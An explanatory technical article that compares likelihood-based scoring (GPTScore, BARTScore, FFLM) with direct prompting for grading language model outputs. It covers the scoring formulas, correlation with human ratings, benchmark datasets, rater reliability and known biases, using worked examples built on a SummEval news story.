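# Likelihood-based scoring (GPTScore) versus direct prompting for evaluating language model outputs

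## How language models grade text and how the grades are tested

Language models write more summaries, translations and chat replies than people can check, so developers often use another language model to grade them. In likelihood-based scoring, the grade comes from the probability that the grading model assigns to the text. The best-known example is GPTScore, which appeared in 2023. In direct prompting, the developer asks the grading model to write a rating and uses that as the grade. An *evaluator* is the grading model together with its prompt and the method used to get a score from it.

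Whoever sets up an evaluator has to choose an *aspect*, the quality to be judged, because which of two texts is better can depend on it. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes several machine-written summaries of a news story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist was filming. One summary reads smoothly but says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Another gets its facts right but breaks down into "caught on camera camera camera". Three experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the smooth summary 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for factual consistency, and the garbled one 1.7 and 5.0.

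### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "the incident was caught on", one would expect "camera" to get a high probability and "a manhole cover" a very low one. These probabilities are conditional: each depends on all the text that came before, including the article and any instruction in the prompt. Multiplying them gives the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule, and for a summary $h$ of $m$ tokens that follows a prompt $x$ it reads:

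$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2 \mid h_1, x) \cdots p(h_m \mid h_1, \ldots, h_{m-1}, x)$$

The product of the token probabilities becomes tiny after a sentence or two, so programs add their logarithms instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which sum to about −4.61, the logarithm of 0.01. A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text was more probable. Extra tokens can lower the sum but never raise it, so many implementations report the average per token. An average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37, and −2.0 to about 0.14.

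### Three ways to read out a score

In likelihood-based scoring, the developer gives the model the article, an instruction such as "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary", and the finished summary, in that order. A program then combines the log-probabilities the model assigns to the summary's tokens into a score, without the model writing any text. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. For the palace story, the developer runs this once per summary, and the summary with the higher score is rated better.

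In direct prompting, the evaluator asks a model to grade a text and uses its written answer as the result, so if the model writes "4", the score is 4. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a typical template, which asks the model to rate a news summary on four named dimensions, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and then supplies the article and the summary. A variant shows two summaries and asks the model to choose "Summary 0" or "Summary 1". Some prompts also define the dimensions. The one in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) explains that fluency concerns individual sentences, while coherence concerns how they fit together.

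The verdict probability uses the same kind of rating prompt, but the program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" through "5" at the digit's position, instead of the digit that the model writes. Suppose the model gives one summary probabilities of 0.3 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.1 for "5", and gives the other 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The most likely written rating is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.8 and 4.2, which breaks the tie. G-Eval, another method from 2023, popularized this approach.

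Likelihood-based scoring and the verdict probability both use token probabilities, but for different tokens. GPTScore uses the probabilities of words in the text being graded, such as "guard", "slipped" and "manhole", while the verdict probability is the probability of a rating, such as "4". A model can give a summary full of unusual names a very low probability as text, yet put nearly all its probability on "5" when asked to rate it.

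### Comparing scores with human ratings

To test an evaluator, researchers have people rate a set of texts on each aspect, run the evaluator on the same texts, and compute a correlation between the two lists. They can't simply subtract one from the other, because a log-probability of −1.3 is not on a scale from 1 to 5. Three correlation coefficients are common, all running from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations.
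- Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores counts. Texts with equal scores share the average of their ranks.
- Kendall's *τ* goes through all pairs of texts. It takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. A version called *τ*<sub>b</sub> adjusts the divisor for ties.

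Suppose three summaries have log-probabilities of −1.0, −1.2 and −4.0 and human ratings of 5, 4 and 3. The Spearman and Kendall coefficients are both 1 because the two measures rank the summaries in the same order, while Pearson is 0.89. The rank coefficients look like the fairer test of GPTScore, since log-probabilities need not change linearly with ratings.

Ties also complicate the comparison, because written ratings often tie and log-probabilities almost never do. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, measured a tie ratio of 0.45 for GPT-4-Turbo when it rated each text once from 1 to 5. Averaging ten sampled ratings reduced the ratio to 0.18. Having more possible values also raised the measured correlation with human ratings under most coefficients, though hardly at all under Kendall's. Part of any gap between two evaluators'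 correlations can therefore come from how many distinct scores each one can give.

### Within one article or across all of them

The choice of texts to compare can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Here are six summaries of two articles, with invented scores. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Article | Log-probability | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
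| 1 | −1.2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Within each article, the evaluator orders the summaries exactly as people do, so Spearman is 1. A *sample-level* correlation averages the coefficients for each source, so it is also 1. A *dataset-level* correlation is computed over all six texts together, which lowers Spearman to about 0.48 (Kendall to 0.45, Pearson to 0.31). Every summary of article 2 is less probable than every summary of article 1, perhaps because the story has rarer words in it, and that difference counts as error when the texts are pooled.

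The pooled correlation can also be higher than the sample-level one. If people had rated the article 1 summaries 4, 4.5 and 5 and the article 2 summaries 1, 1.5 and 2, in the order of the table, the evaluator would have ranked the summaries within each article backwards. The sample-level Spearman correlation would be −1, but the pooled correlation would be 0.54.

Pooling scores across articles would probably hurt likelihood-based scoring more than direct prompting, because a written rating is at least meant to mean the same thing from one article to the next, and a log-probability isn't. Fu and colleagues report sample-level correlations for summarization, translation and data-to-text (turning tables into sentences), but dataset-level correlations for dialogue, so their dialogue and summarization figures measure different things.

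System-level correlation averages the scores of each text-writing system before comparing systems, which tends to make evaluators look better. For GPT-4-Turbo, Gao and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.92 between systems but only about 0.35 among the outputs of a single system, averaged over their datasets. They compared twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient on 32 metrics, and on SummEval no two combinations ranked the metrics identically. Pooled Pearson gave the most repeatable rankings. When they split the data at random, the rankings from the two halves agreed at an average Kendall of 0.77, against 0.74 for sample-level Spearman. This is only a modest argument for pooling, since a repeatable measure can still reward the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues also cite translation research by Perrella and colleagues, which found that pooling can treat metrics unfairly.

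### SummEval, FED and MQM

Papers in this literature often use the same three sets of human ratings. One of them, SummEval, covers summarization. Fabbri and colleagues took the summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles, 1,600 in all, and had three experts and five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The models date from 2017 to 2019, and most copied from the articles so faithfully that they scored above 4.6 for consistency, which leaves little difference between them. Gao and colleagues report a tie ratio of 0.67 for the human consistency ratings, compared with 0.10 for coherence.

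FED is a dialogue dataset from Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*. It has 124 conversations: 40 between a person and the chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowd workers judged each conversation on eighteen qualities, eight for single replies (such as "interesting" and "relevant") and ten for the whole conversation (such as "coherent" and "likeable"), plus an overall impression. No two systems answered the same turn, so a source has no competing replies to rank, and dataset-level correlation is the only natural choice. The paper also introduces a metric called FED, which scores a reply by the probability that a dialogue model would follow it with a remark such as "That is really interesting!"

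MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, is a scheme for marking errors in translations. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators apply it to English–German and Chinese–English news translations from a 2020 competition. A major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and a completely garbled segment scores 25. A segment with one major and two minor errors would normally score 7. Lower scores mean better translations, so anyone computing a correlation has to flip the sign. Fu and colleagues used the Chinese–English part of the data.

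### When the raters disagree

These tests use human ratings as the standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, call this approach convergent validity, which means judging a new measure by how well it agrees with an accepted one. They doubt that the human ratings are trustworthy enough to be the accepted measure. They also found papers that use SummEval differently from its original raters, for instance by scoring fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100.

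The crowd ratings in SummEval give good reason to doubt human scores. Crowd workers rated the palace summary with the false claim higher for consistency (3.4) than the accurate one (3.2), and over the whole dataset the correlation between crowd and expert ratings was close to zero. Fabbri and colleagues tested metrics against the expert ratings only, which seems right, but the experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement in the first round was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their larger disagreements, but they could see each other's scores by then, so their second-round judgements weren't independent. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement by aspect, with 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance. All three experts agreed on the relevance rating for only 14% of the summaries.

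Mehri and Eskenazi calculated FED's higher agreement figures after removing outlying labels. They dropped the label furthest from the mean whenever it lay more than half a standard deviation away. When five labels are not all equal, the furthest one always exceeds that distance, so the rule removes a dissenting label from practically every disagreement. After this filtering, the correlation between one worker's answers and the average of the others ranged from 0.52 for "understandable" to 0.84 for error recovery. *FineD-Eval* (2022) lists agreement of only about 0.57 for a larger set of 2,200 chatbot dialogues with the same conversation-level qualities. For MQM, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English.

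Noise like this limits the correlation any evaluator can reach with the averaged ratings. Suppose each rating is a true value plus independent error, and let the reliability *R* be the share of the variance in the averaged ratings that comes from the true values. An evaluator that recovered the true values exactly would have a Pearson correlation of √*R* with the averages. In a study of spoken English tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the reliability with 80 raters was 0.979 and the limit was 0.99, but a single rater correlated with the consensus at only 0.62.

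If the 0.40 for relevance is roughly the reliability of one of SummEval's three experts, the standard formula for averaging gives a reliability of 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67 for the three together. An evaluator's correlation with their average then has a ceiling of about 0.82, while one expert checked against the average of the other two would reach only about 0.48. These figures are rough because the experts' errors were not independent after the second round. Still, an evaluator at 0.55 could match people better than a typical expert does and be far from perfect. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay grading, that a machine can agree with the average of two human graders more closely than the graders agree with each other.

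Disagreement among human raters can also make an evaluator look good. Elangovan and colleagues split SummEval by how far the experts agreed and tested Mistral Large 2 with a rating prompt. On the summaries whose relevance the experts disagreed about most, the experts' alpha with each other was −0.09 and the model's alpha with their median was 0.32, so the model seemed to outperform the experts. On the summaries where all three experts agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.43. Random labels produced a similar illusion in a simulation, because when two people disagree, a random third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

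An evaluator can correlate poorly with human ratings even when the raters agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses with an average pairwise Pearson correlation of 0.967. Rater noise doesn't explain a low correlation with ratings this consistent, so an evaluator that gets one is grading differently from people.

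## How GPTScore turns the probability of a text into a score

GPTScore builds on BARTScore, an earlier metric that also grades a text by its probability but doesn't tell the model which quality to judge. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), who introduced BARTScore, argued that evaluating a text is much like generating it. For example, a model trained to write summaries should give a good summary of an article a higher probability than a bad one, so its probabilities can serve as grades.

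### BARTScore

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder reads an input text and a decoder produces an output text token by token. To grade a summary, a program gives the article to the encoder and the finished summary to the decoder. BARTScore is the average log-probability that BART assigns to the summary's tokens. Unlike some other metrics of the time, it needs no human ratings for training.

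Yuan and colleagues also tried training BART further before using it to grade. One version was trained to summarize news stories from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. On SummEval, this raised the Spearman correlation with human coherence ratings from 0.322 to 0.448. ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference, reached only 0.167. SummEval's articles come from the same news collection, so this version of BART had trained on very similar text. The same version was also tested on spotting factual errors, using 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary. It gave the correct summary the higher probability 83.6% of the time, while people picked the correct one 83.9% of the time.

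Short prompts helped in some cases. Adding "such as" to the translated text raised the Kendall correlation for German–English translation from 0.205 to 0.238. For summaries, Yuan and colleagues wrote 70 phrases like "in short" and "to sum up", none of which described a quality to look for. They scored each summary once with every phrase and averaged the results. Almost all of the phrases helped when raters had judged how well a text covered the important content, but only a few helped when they had judged factual correctness.

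BARTScore gives a summary the same score for coherence, fluency and factual consistency, because Yuan and colleagues used the probability of the summary given the article for all three. This fails for SummEval's two palace summaries, one of which was fluent but false and the other accurate but garbled. Whichever has the higher BARTScore is ranked as both more fluent and more consistent, so one of the two rankings must be wrong.

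### Naming the aspect in the prompt

GPTScore describes the aspect to be graded in the prompt. Fu and colleagues released the method as a preprint in February 2023 and published it in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They reasoned that because newer models could follow instructions, one model could grade any aspect a developer could describe, without further training. A developer can adapt GPTScore to a new task by writing a new sentence in the prompt, whereas BARTScore had to be retrained.

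The prompt combines a task description with an aspect definition. For the fluency of a summary, the template is:

> Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {article}
>
> Tl;dr {summary}

"Tl;dr" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and people often write it just before a short summary. Fu and colleagues took this part of the template from an example prompt that OpenAI had published. The templates for other aspects differ by only a few words. The coherence template uses the phrase "a coherent summary", and the factuality template uses "a summary with consistent facts".

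The summary to be graded already follows "Tl;dr", so the model doesn't generate any text. The developer can also put a few example articles with their summaries, called demonstrations, at the start of the prompt.

### The formula

Fu and colleagues define the score as follows:

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S),\, \theta\big)$$

- $h$ is the text being graded. It has $m$ tokens, $h_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the text before that position.
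- $d$ is the task description, such as the request for a summary.
- $a$ is the aspect definition, which in the template above is "fluent and grammatical".
- $S$ is the text that the model needs for comparison, either the source or a reference.
- $T$ is the template that arranges $d$, $a$ and $S$ into a prompt.
- $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model. The same summary gets a different score from a different model.
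- $w_t$ is the weight of the token at position $t$.

The sum runs over the tokens of $h$ only, so it leaves out the probabilities of the instruction and the article. These two texts affect the score only by making the words of the summary more or less probable.

Fu and colleagues give every token the same weight. Yuan and colleagues had tried alternatives for BARTScore, such as ignoring very common words or giving rare words more weight, and none worked better than equal weights.

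If the weights are equal, the score can still be either the total log-probability, with each weight set to 1, or the average per token, with each weight set to 1/*m*. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) explicitly writes BARTScore as an average, and later users usually describe GPTScore that way too. The total, which EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* calls the unnormalized score, is simpler. Both versions rank texts of equal length the same way, but they can rank texts of different lengths differently. For example, a summary of 20 tokens with an average of −1.0 has a total of −20, and one of 30 tokens with an average of −0.8 has a total of −24, so the longer summary scores higher on the average but lower on the total.

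### A worked example

Suppose a model grades two summaries of the palace story, "Guard slips at palace" (A) and "Guard skids at palace" (B). The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | Guard | slips / skids | at | palace | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | | |
| A, log-probability | −0.69 | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −2.81 | −0.70 |
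| B, probability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | | |
| B, log-probability | −0.69 | −3.00 | −0.51 | −0.69 | −4.89 | −1.22 |

Summary A scores higher because of one word in B, "skids", which contributes −3.00 to B's total. That alone is lower than A's total of −2.81. Even if the model gave B's other three words a probability of 1, they would contribute zero and B would still score lower. The logarithm makes one very improbable token count for more than several fairly probable ones.

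"Skids" is a reasonable word for what happened to the guard. If B had used "faints" instead and the model had given it the same probability of 0.05, the score would have been the same, although the summary would be false. The score depends only on how unexpected each word is, and a word can be unexpected because it is wrong or just because it is unusual.

In real summaries, unlike in this example, changing one word usually changes the probabilities of the words after it. Real summaries are also longer, so a single word affects the average less. In a summary of 50 tokens, the same swap would lower the average by about 0.04 instead of 0.52. That could still decide the order of two summaries whose scores are otherwise close.

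### Scoring from the source or from a reference

The comparison text $S$ can be the source or a human-written reference, and the choice changes what the score measures. Yuan and colleagues described four options for BARTScore:

- **Source to hypothesis** is the probability of the graded text given the source. It needs no reference.
- **Reference to hypothesis** is the probability of the graded text given the reference. It drops when the graded text contains something that the reference doesn't.
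- **Hypothesis to reference** is the probability of the reference given the graded text. It drops when the graded text leaves something out.
- The fourth option is the average of the two reference-based scores.

Suppose the reference is "A tourist filmed a palace guard slipping on a manhole cover" and the summary is "A palace guard slipped". A model given the reference would assign the summary's words high probabilities, so the reference-to-hypothesis score is high. In the other direction, a model given only the summary would assign "tourist" and "manhole" low probabilities, so the score is low. Scoring the reference given the summary is therefore a sensible way to measure coverage but a poor way to measure fluency, because the scored tokens belong to the reference and not to the text being graded.

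Fu and colleagues tried to match the direction of scoring to how the human raters had made their judgments. SummEval's raters compared summaries with the articles, so for coherence and consistency GPTScore uses the probability of the summary given the article. The reference-based templates contain an instruction to rewrite a text, followed by the two texts joined with "In other words", a phrase also used in BARTScore's prompts. Swapping the two texts reverses the direction.

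Fu and colleagues describe their scoring of translations inconsistently. In the preprint's section on scoring directions, they say they scored translations from the source because the source and the translation are in different languages, but that is a reason not to use the source. In the results section, they treat translation as a paraphrasing task, and the translation templates in the appendix have places for a reference and a hypothesis but not for a source. It is therefore much more likely that they scored translations using references.

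The preprint has the same problem with data-to-text, where the source is a table of facts. Fu and colleagues corrected this in the NAACL version, where they say they scored the text from the reference. The corresponding section no longer mentions translation.

### The harmonic mean in the code

GPTScore's published code may not match its formula. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPTScore and other ways of grading with language models on programming tasks. They report that the GPTScore paper defines the score as the average log-probability of the text given the source, but that the code takes the harmonic mean of two reference-based scores, one for the text given the reference and one for the reference given the text.

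The harmonic mean of two numbers $x$ and $y$ is $2xy/(x+y)$. People often use it to combine precision and recall because, with positive numbers, it stays close to the smaller one, so a high score requires both to be good. Log-probabilities are negative, so their harmonic mean is instead closer to the better score than the ordinary average is. A text that scores −1 in one direction and −3 in the other has a harmonic mean of −1.5 and an ordinary average of −2. A text that scores −1.8 in both directions gets −1.8 either way, so it ranks higher than the first text under the ordinary average but lower under the harmonic mean. A text that leaves out a lot can therefore do well under the harmonic mean as long as everything it does contain is predictable.

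The code and the formula might not conflict. Every example in the instructions for Fu and colleagues' code repository runs a data-to-text script, and all the data-to-text templates are reference-based. Fu and colleagues may have used the harmonic mean to score data-to-text, and perhaps translation, and followed the formula for summarization, with the article as $S$.

Wang and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by adding the source to the prompt in both directions, which produced a third version of the method. They ran it on davinci-002 because OpenAI's later models return log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens. Two studies that report "GPTScore" results may therefore have used different formulas as well as different models.

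### The 2023 results

Fu and colleagues tested 19 models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT (Meta) and FLAN-T5 (Google) families. The smallest was FLAN-T5-small, with 80 million parameters, and the largest were two versions of GPT-3, with 175 billion each. All of them predate ChatGPT, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The abstract mentions 22 aspects and 37 datasets, but the preprint's appendix lists only nine datasets. The figure of 37 seems to count each combination of dataset and aspect separately, so that SummEval, with its four aspects, counts as four. Adding up the appendix's list this way gives exactly 37. To save on GPT-3 fees, Fu and colleagues used only 40 randomly chosen samples from each summarization dataset and 100 from each dialogue and data-to-text dataset.

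These are some of the Spearman correlations on SummEval. The GPTScore rows use prompts that name the aspect.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.141 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.262 |
| BARTScore | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.246 | 0.289 |
| BARTScore, trained on news summaries | 0.425 | 0.358 | 0.381 | 0.359 |
| GPTScore, FLAN-T5-L (770 million) | 0.451 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
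| GPTScore, OPT-66B (66 billion) | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.380 | 0.337 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 (175 billion) | 0.401 | 0.475 | 0.410 | 0.343 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 (175 billion) | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 |
| GPTScore, average of 19 models | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.322 |

GPTScore clearly beats ROUGE-1 and the basic version of BARTScore. It roughly matches the BARTScore trained on news summaries, which averages 0.381 over the four aspects, while the 19 GPTScore models average 0.378. GPTScore does better on consistency and worse on relevance, where text-davinci-003 is the only one of the 19 to beat that BARTScore. Matching a trained metric without extra training is still useful, because a developer with a new kind of text may have no data to train on.

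Naming the aspect in the instruction raised the average correlations by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of GPTScore's advantage over the basic BARTScore must come from the models.

Larger models weren't reliably better either. FLAN-T5-L averaged 0.411 over the four aspects, about the same as text-davinci-001 (0.407), which has more than 200 times as many parameters. FLAN-T5 models were trained on a large collection of written instructions, which may help them with prompts like these.

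On other datasets the results were mixed:

- **RealSumm.** Human raters checked how much of a reference summary's content each machine summary covered. ROUGE-1 reached 0.464, ahead of BARTScore (0.431) and the GPTScore average (0.398). Yuan and colleagues had found the same order on this dataset in 2021, with 0.498 for ROUGE-1 and 0.441 for BARTScore.
- **QAGS-XSUM.** This dataset tests factual accuracy on 239 very short news summaries. The GPTScore average was a Pearson correlation of only 0.202, and the best model, FLAN-T5-L, reached 0.288.
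- **Newsroom.** GPTScore models averaged between 0.645 and 0.715, depending on the aspect, but BARTScore without extra training already reached 0.631 to 0.703. Yuan and colleagues point out that only seven systems wrote these summaries and that their quality is easy to tell apart.
- **MQM (Chinese–English).** The GPTScore average for overall translation quality was 0.321, compared with 0.175 for ROUGE-1. For fluency it was only 0.111.

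ROUGE-1's lead on RealSumm isn't surprising, since counting the words a summary shares with a reference comes close to what the raters did. Fu and colleagues don't state which scoring direction they used for this dataset. If they scored summaries from the article, the prompt didn't contain the reference that the raters checked against.

### text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003

The GPTScore paper compares two versions of GPT-3 with the same number of parameters: text-davinci-001 and the newer text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On the FED dialogue data, the newer model's scores agreed less with human ratings. Its average Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.135 for whole conversations and 0.328 for single replies, compared with 0.543 and 0.383 for text-davinci-001.

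Fu and colleagues swap these gaps in the text of both versions of the paper, giving 40.8 points for single replies and 5.5 for whole conversations. The averages in their results table, which match the scores for the individual qualities, show the larger gap for whole conversations, where text-davinci-001 was ahead on all ten qualities. For diversity it had 0.628 and text-davinci-003 had −0.066, slightly worse than would be expected from random scores. For single replies, text-davinci-001 was ahead on seven of eight qualities, and text-davinci-003 did much better on the eighth, fluency (0.367 against 0.160).

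The dialogue prompts in Fu and colleagues' preprint measure the probability of a verdict, not of the dialogue, although the paper presents the result as GPTScore. According to the appendix, each prompt contains the conversation and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, and ends with the fixed answer "Yes". The score is the log-probability of that answer. The dialogue results therefore don't support the conclusion that tuning on human feedback damages likelihood-based scoring.

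One of the questions asks whether the responses are "generic or specific", which can't sensibly be answered yes or no. Specificity was text-davinci-003's worst quality for single replies (0.151) and text-davinci-001's second worst (0.214).

On tasks where GPTScore uses the probability of a text, the two models have similar results. The summarization rows below show averages over each dataset's four aspects, using prompts that name the aspect. The translation row is for overall quality without demonstrations.

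| Data | What the model scores | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, whole conversations | the answer "Yes" | 0.543 | 0.135 |
| FED, single replies | the answer "Yes" | 0.383 | 0.328 |
| SummEval | the summary | 0.407 | 0.417 |
| Newsroom | the summary | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| MQM | the translation or reference | 0.326 | 0.328 |

The newer model is slightly ahead in the last three rows. Fu and colleagues write that text-davinci-003 is significantly better on summarization, although they say in their introduction that it is worse in most settings. But the older model did better on translation when the prompt included twelve demonstrations (0.391 against 0.325).

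The comparison can't show why text-davinci-003 did so badly on conversations. The FED rows differ from the others in both the task and the kind of probability, and either difference could be responsible. Fu and colleagues say they can't explain the result until OpenAI reveals more about how it trained the models. Tuning on human feedback may have changed the model's answers to yes-or-no questions more than its predictions of ordinary text.

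The dialogue results also overstate GPTScore's advantage over BARTScore, because the two metrics scored different text. BARTScore scored the dialogue itself and averaged only 0.058 on whole conversations, while GPTScore scored the word "Yes". DynaEval, a metric trained specifically on dialogue, is a fairer comparison. It reached 0.398, and text-davinci-001 was the only one of the five GPT-3 models to exceed that.

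## Why a probable text is not always a good text

BARTScore and GPTScore assume that a language model gives better texts higher probabilities. This is often true, because most training text is at least grammatical. But a text can also be probable because its wording is common, because it repeats itself, or because a similar model wrote it.

### The prior and the contribution of the source

Adding and subtracting $\log p(h)$ splits the log-probability of a text $h$ given a prompt $x$ into two terms:

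$$\log p(h \mid x) = \log p(h) + \big[\log p(h \mid x) - \log p(h)\big]$$

The first term, the prior, is the log-probability of the text when the model is not given the source. Common wording raises it regardless of what the source contains. The term in brackets is the pointwise mutual information of the text and the source, which measures how much the source raises or lowers the text's log-probability.

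Suppose a model scores two summaries of the palace story, one true and one false. The numbers are invented.

| Summary | Prior | Contribution of the article | Log-probability given the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A guard slipped on a manhole cover" | −26 | +15 | −11 |
| "A guard slipped on the wet floor" | −17 | +7 | −10 |

The article supports the true summary much more strongly, but the false one still scores one point higher because people slip on wet floors more often than on manhole covers. A strong model would probably get this pair right, since it could copy "manhole cover" from the article. The prior matters more when the source doesn't determine the wording, as in chat. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so it can score higher than a specific and useful answer.

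The prior is mostly noise when scoring factual consistency, but it is useful for some other aspects, such as fluency. An ungrammatical sentence usually has a low prior, so removing the prior would make a fluency score worse.

### FFLM

Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, introduced a metric called FFLM that tries to isolate what the source contributes. It measures only faithfulness, meaning whether a summary agrees with its article. FFLM combines three comparisons, all made with the same model:

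- **The summary with and without the article.** This is the term in brackets above, averaged over tokens. A faithful summary should become more probable when the model sees the article.
- **The article with and without the summary.** A faithful summary should also make the article easier to predict.
- **The summary with and without an extra copy of itself.** The model scores the summary after the article, and then again with a copy of the summary placed before the article. If the article already supports the summary, the copy adds little. If it doesn't, the copy raises the probabilities a lot.

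For an article $x$ of $n$ tokens and a summary $h$ of $m$ tokens, the three terms are:

$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(h_t \mid x)}\big[\log p(h_t \mid x) - \log p(h_t)\big]$$

$$\Delta_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{p(x_t \mid h)}\big[\log p(x_t \mid h) - \log p(x_t)\big]$$

$$\Delta_{copy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(h_t \mid x)}\big[\log p(h_t \mid x) - \log p(h_t \mid h, x)\big]$$

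$$\text{FFLM} = \alpha\,\Delta_h + \beta\,\Delta_x + \delta\,\Delta_{copy}$$

Every probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the same text, which the formulas leave out for brevity. The weights α, β and δ add up to 1. For comparisons with human ratings, Jia and colleagues set them to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Jia and colleagues wanted to give more weight to improbable tokens, where unfaithful content tends to appear. The factor $e^p$ is an odd choice for this because it gives more weight to probable tokens, rising from 1 for an impossible token to 2.72 for a certain one. It still seems to help, since removing it lowered the Spearman correlation on SummEval from 0.469 to 0.454.

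The next table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of faithfulness. QAGS-CNN is the counterpart of QAGS-XSUM for CNN/Daily Mail stories. The first four rows use LLaMa-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the last uses BART trained on news summaries.

| Score | SummEval | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ<sub>h</sub> only | 0.205 | 0.075 | 0.213 |
| Δ<sub>x</sub> only | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.032 |
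| Δ<sub>copy</sub> only | 0.463 | 0.679 | 0.180 |
| FFLM | 0.469 | 0.653 | 0.271 |
| BARTScore | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.097 |

Subtracting the prior, the obvious correction, works badly by itself, particularly on QAGS-CNN, possibly because it gives too much credit for rare words. The article raises the probability of a summary full of names more than that of a plainly worded summary that is just as faithful. On the first two datasets, most of FFLM's performance comes from the comparison with the extra copy. Wang and colleagues leave out this component when they describe FFLM as the difference between the probabilities with and without the source.

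Jia and colleagues also compared FFLM with direct prompting on the same models, which few studies do. On SummEval, LLaMa-7B reached 0.469 with FFLM and 0.115 with the best of several rating prompts. Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMa trained further to follow instructions, reached 0.472 and 0.119, so the extra training barely affected the likelihood-based score. These small models from 2023 were poor at answering rating prompts, so the gap is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

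### Total or average

The total log-probability penalizes every extra token, even one that adds an important fact, while predictable padding raises the average. Adding four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each to "Guard slips at palace", from the earlier worked example, would lower the total from −2.81 to −3.23 but raise the average from −0.70 to −0.40. The padding could be a stock phrase or the rest of a long name, such as "Palace" after "Buckingham", where it is almost certain.

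In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) correlated the scores of 20 likelihood-based evaluators with summary length. Without reference summaries, most versions of BARTScore and GPTScore gave higher scores to longer summaries, while evaluators trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, gave higher scores to shorter ones. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model as well as the formula. Longer summaries can also be better because they cover more of the article, and Liu and colleagues didn't separate this from a preference for length itself.

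### Equally good paraphrases

A model has to divide its probability among all the ways of expressing the same thing. Suppose that after reading the palace story it gives "slips" a probability of 0.4, "falls" 0.3, "trips" 0.15 and "skids" 0.05. These words describe roughly the same event and have a total probability of 0.9, but a summary with "skids" still scores much lower than one with "slips", as in the earlier example. To score the meaning rather than the wording, a program would have to add up the probabilities of every possible paraphrase, and there are far too many.

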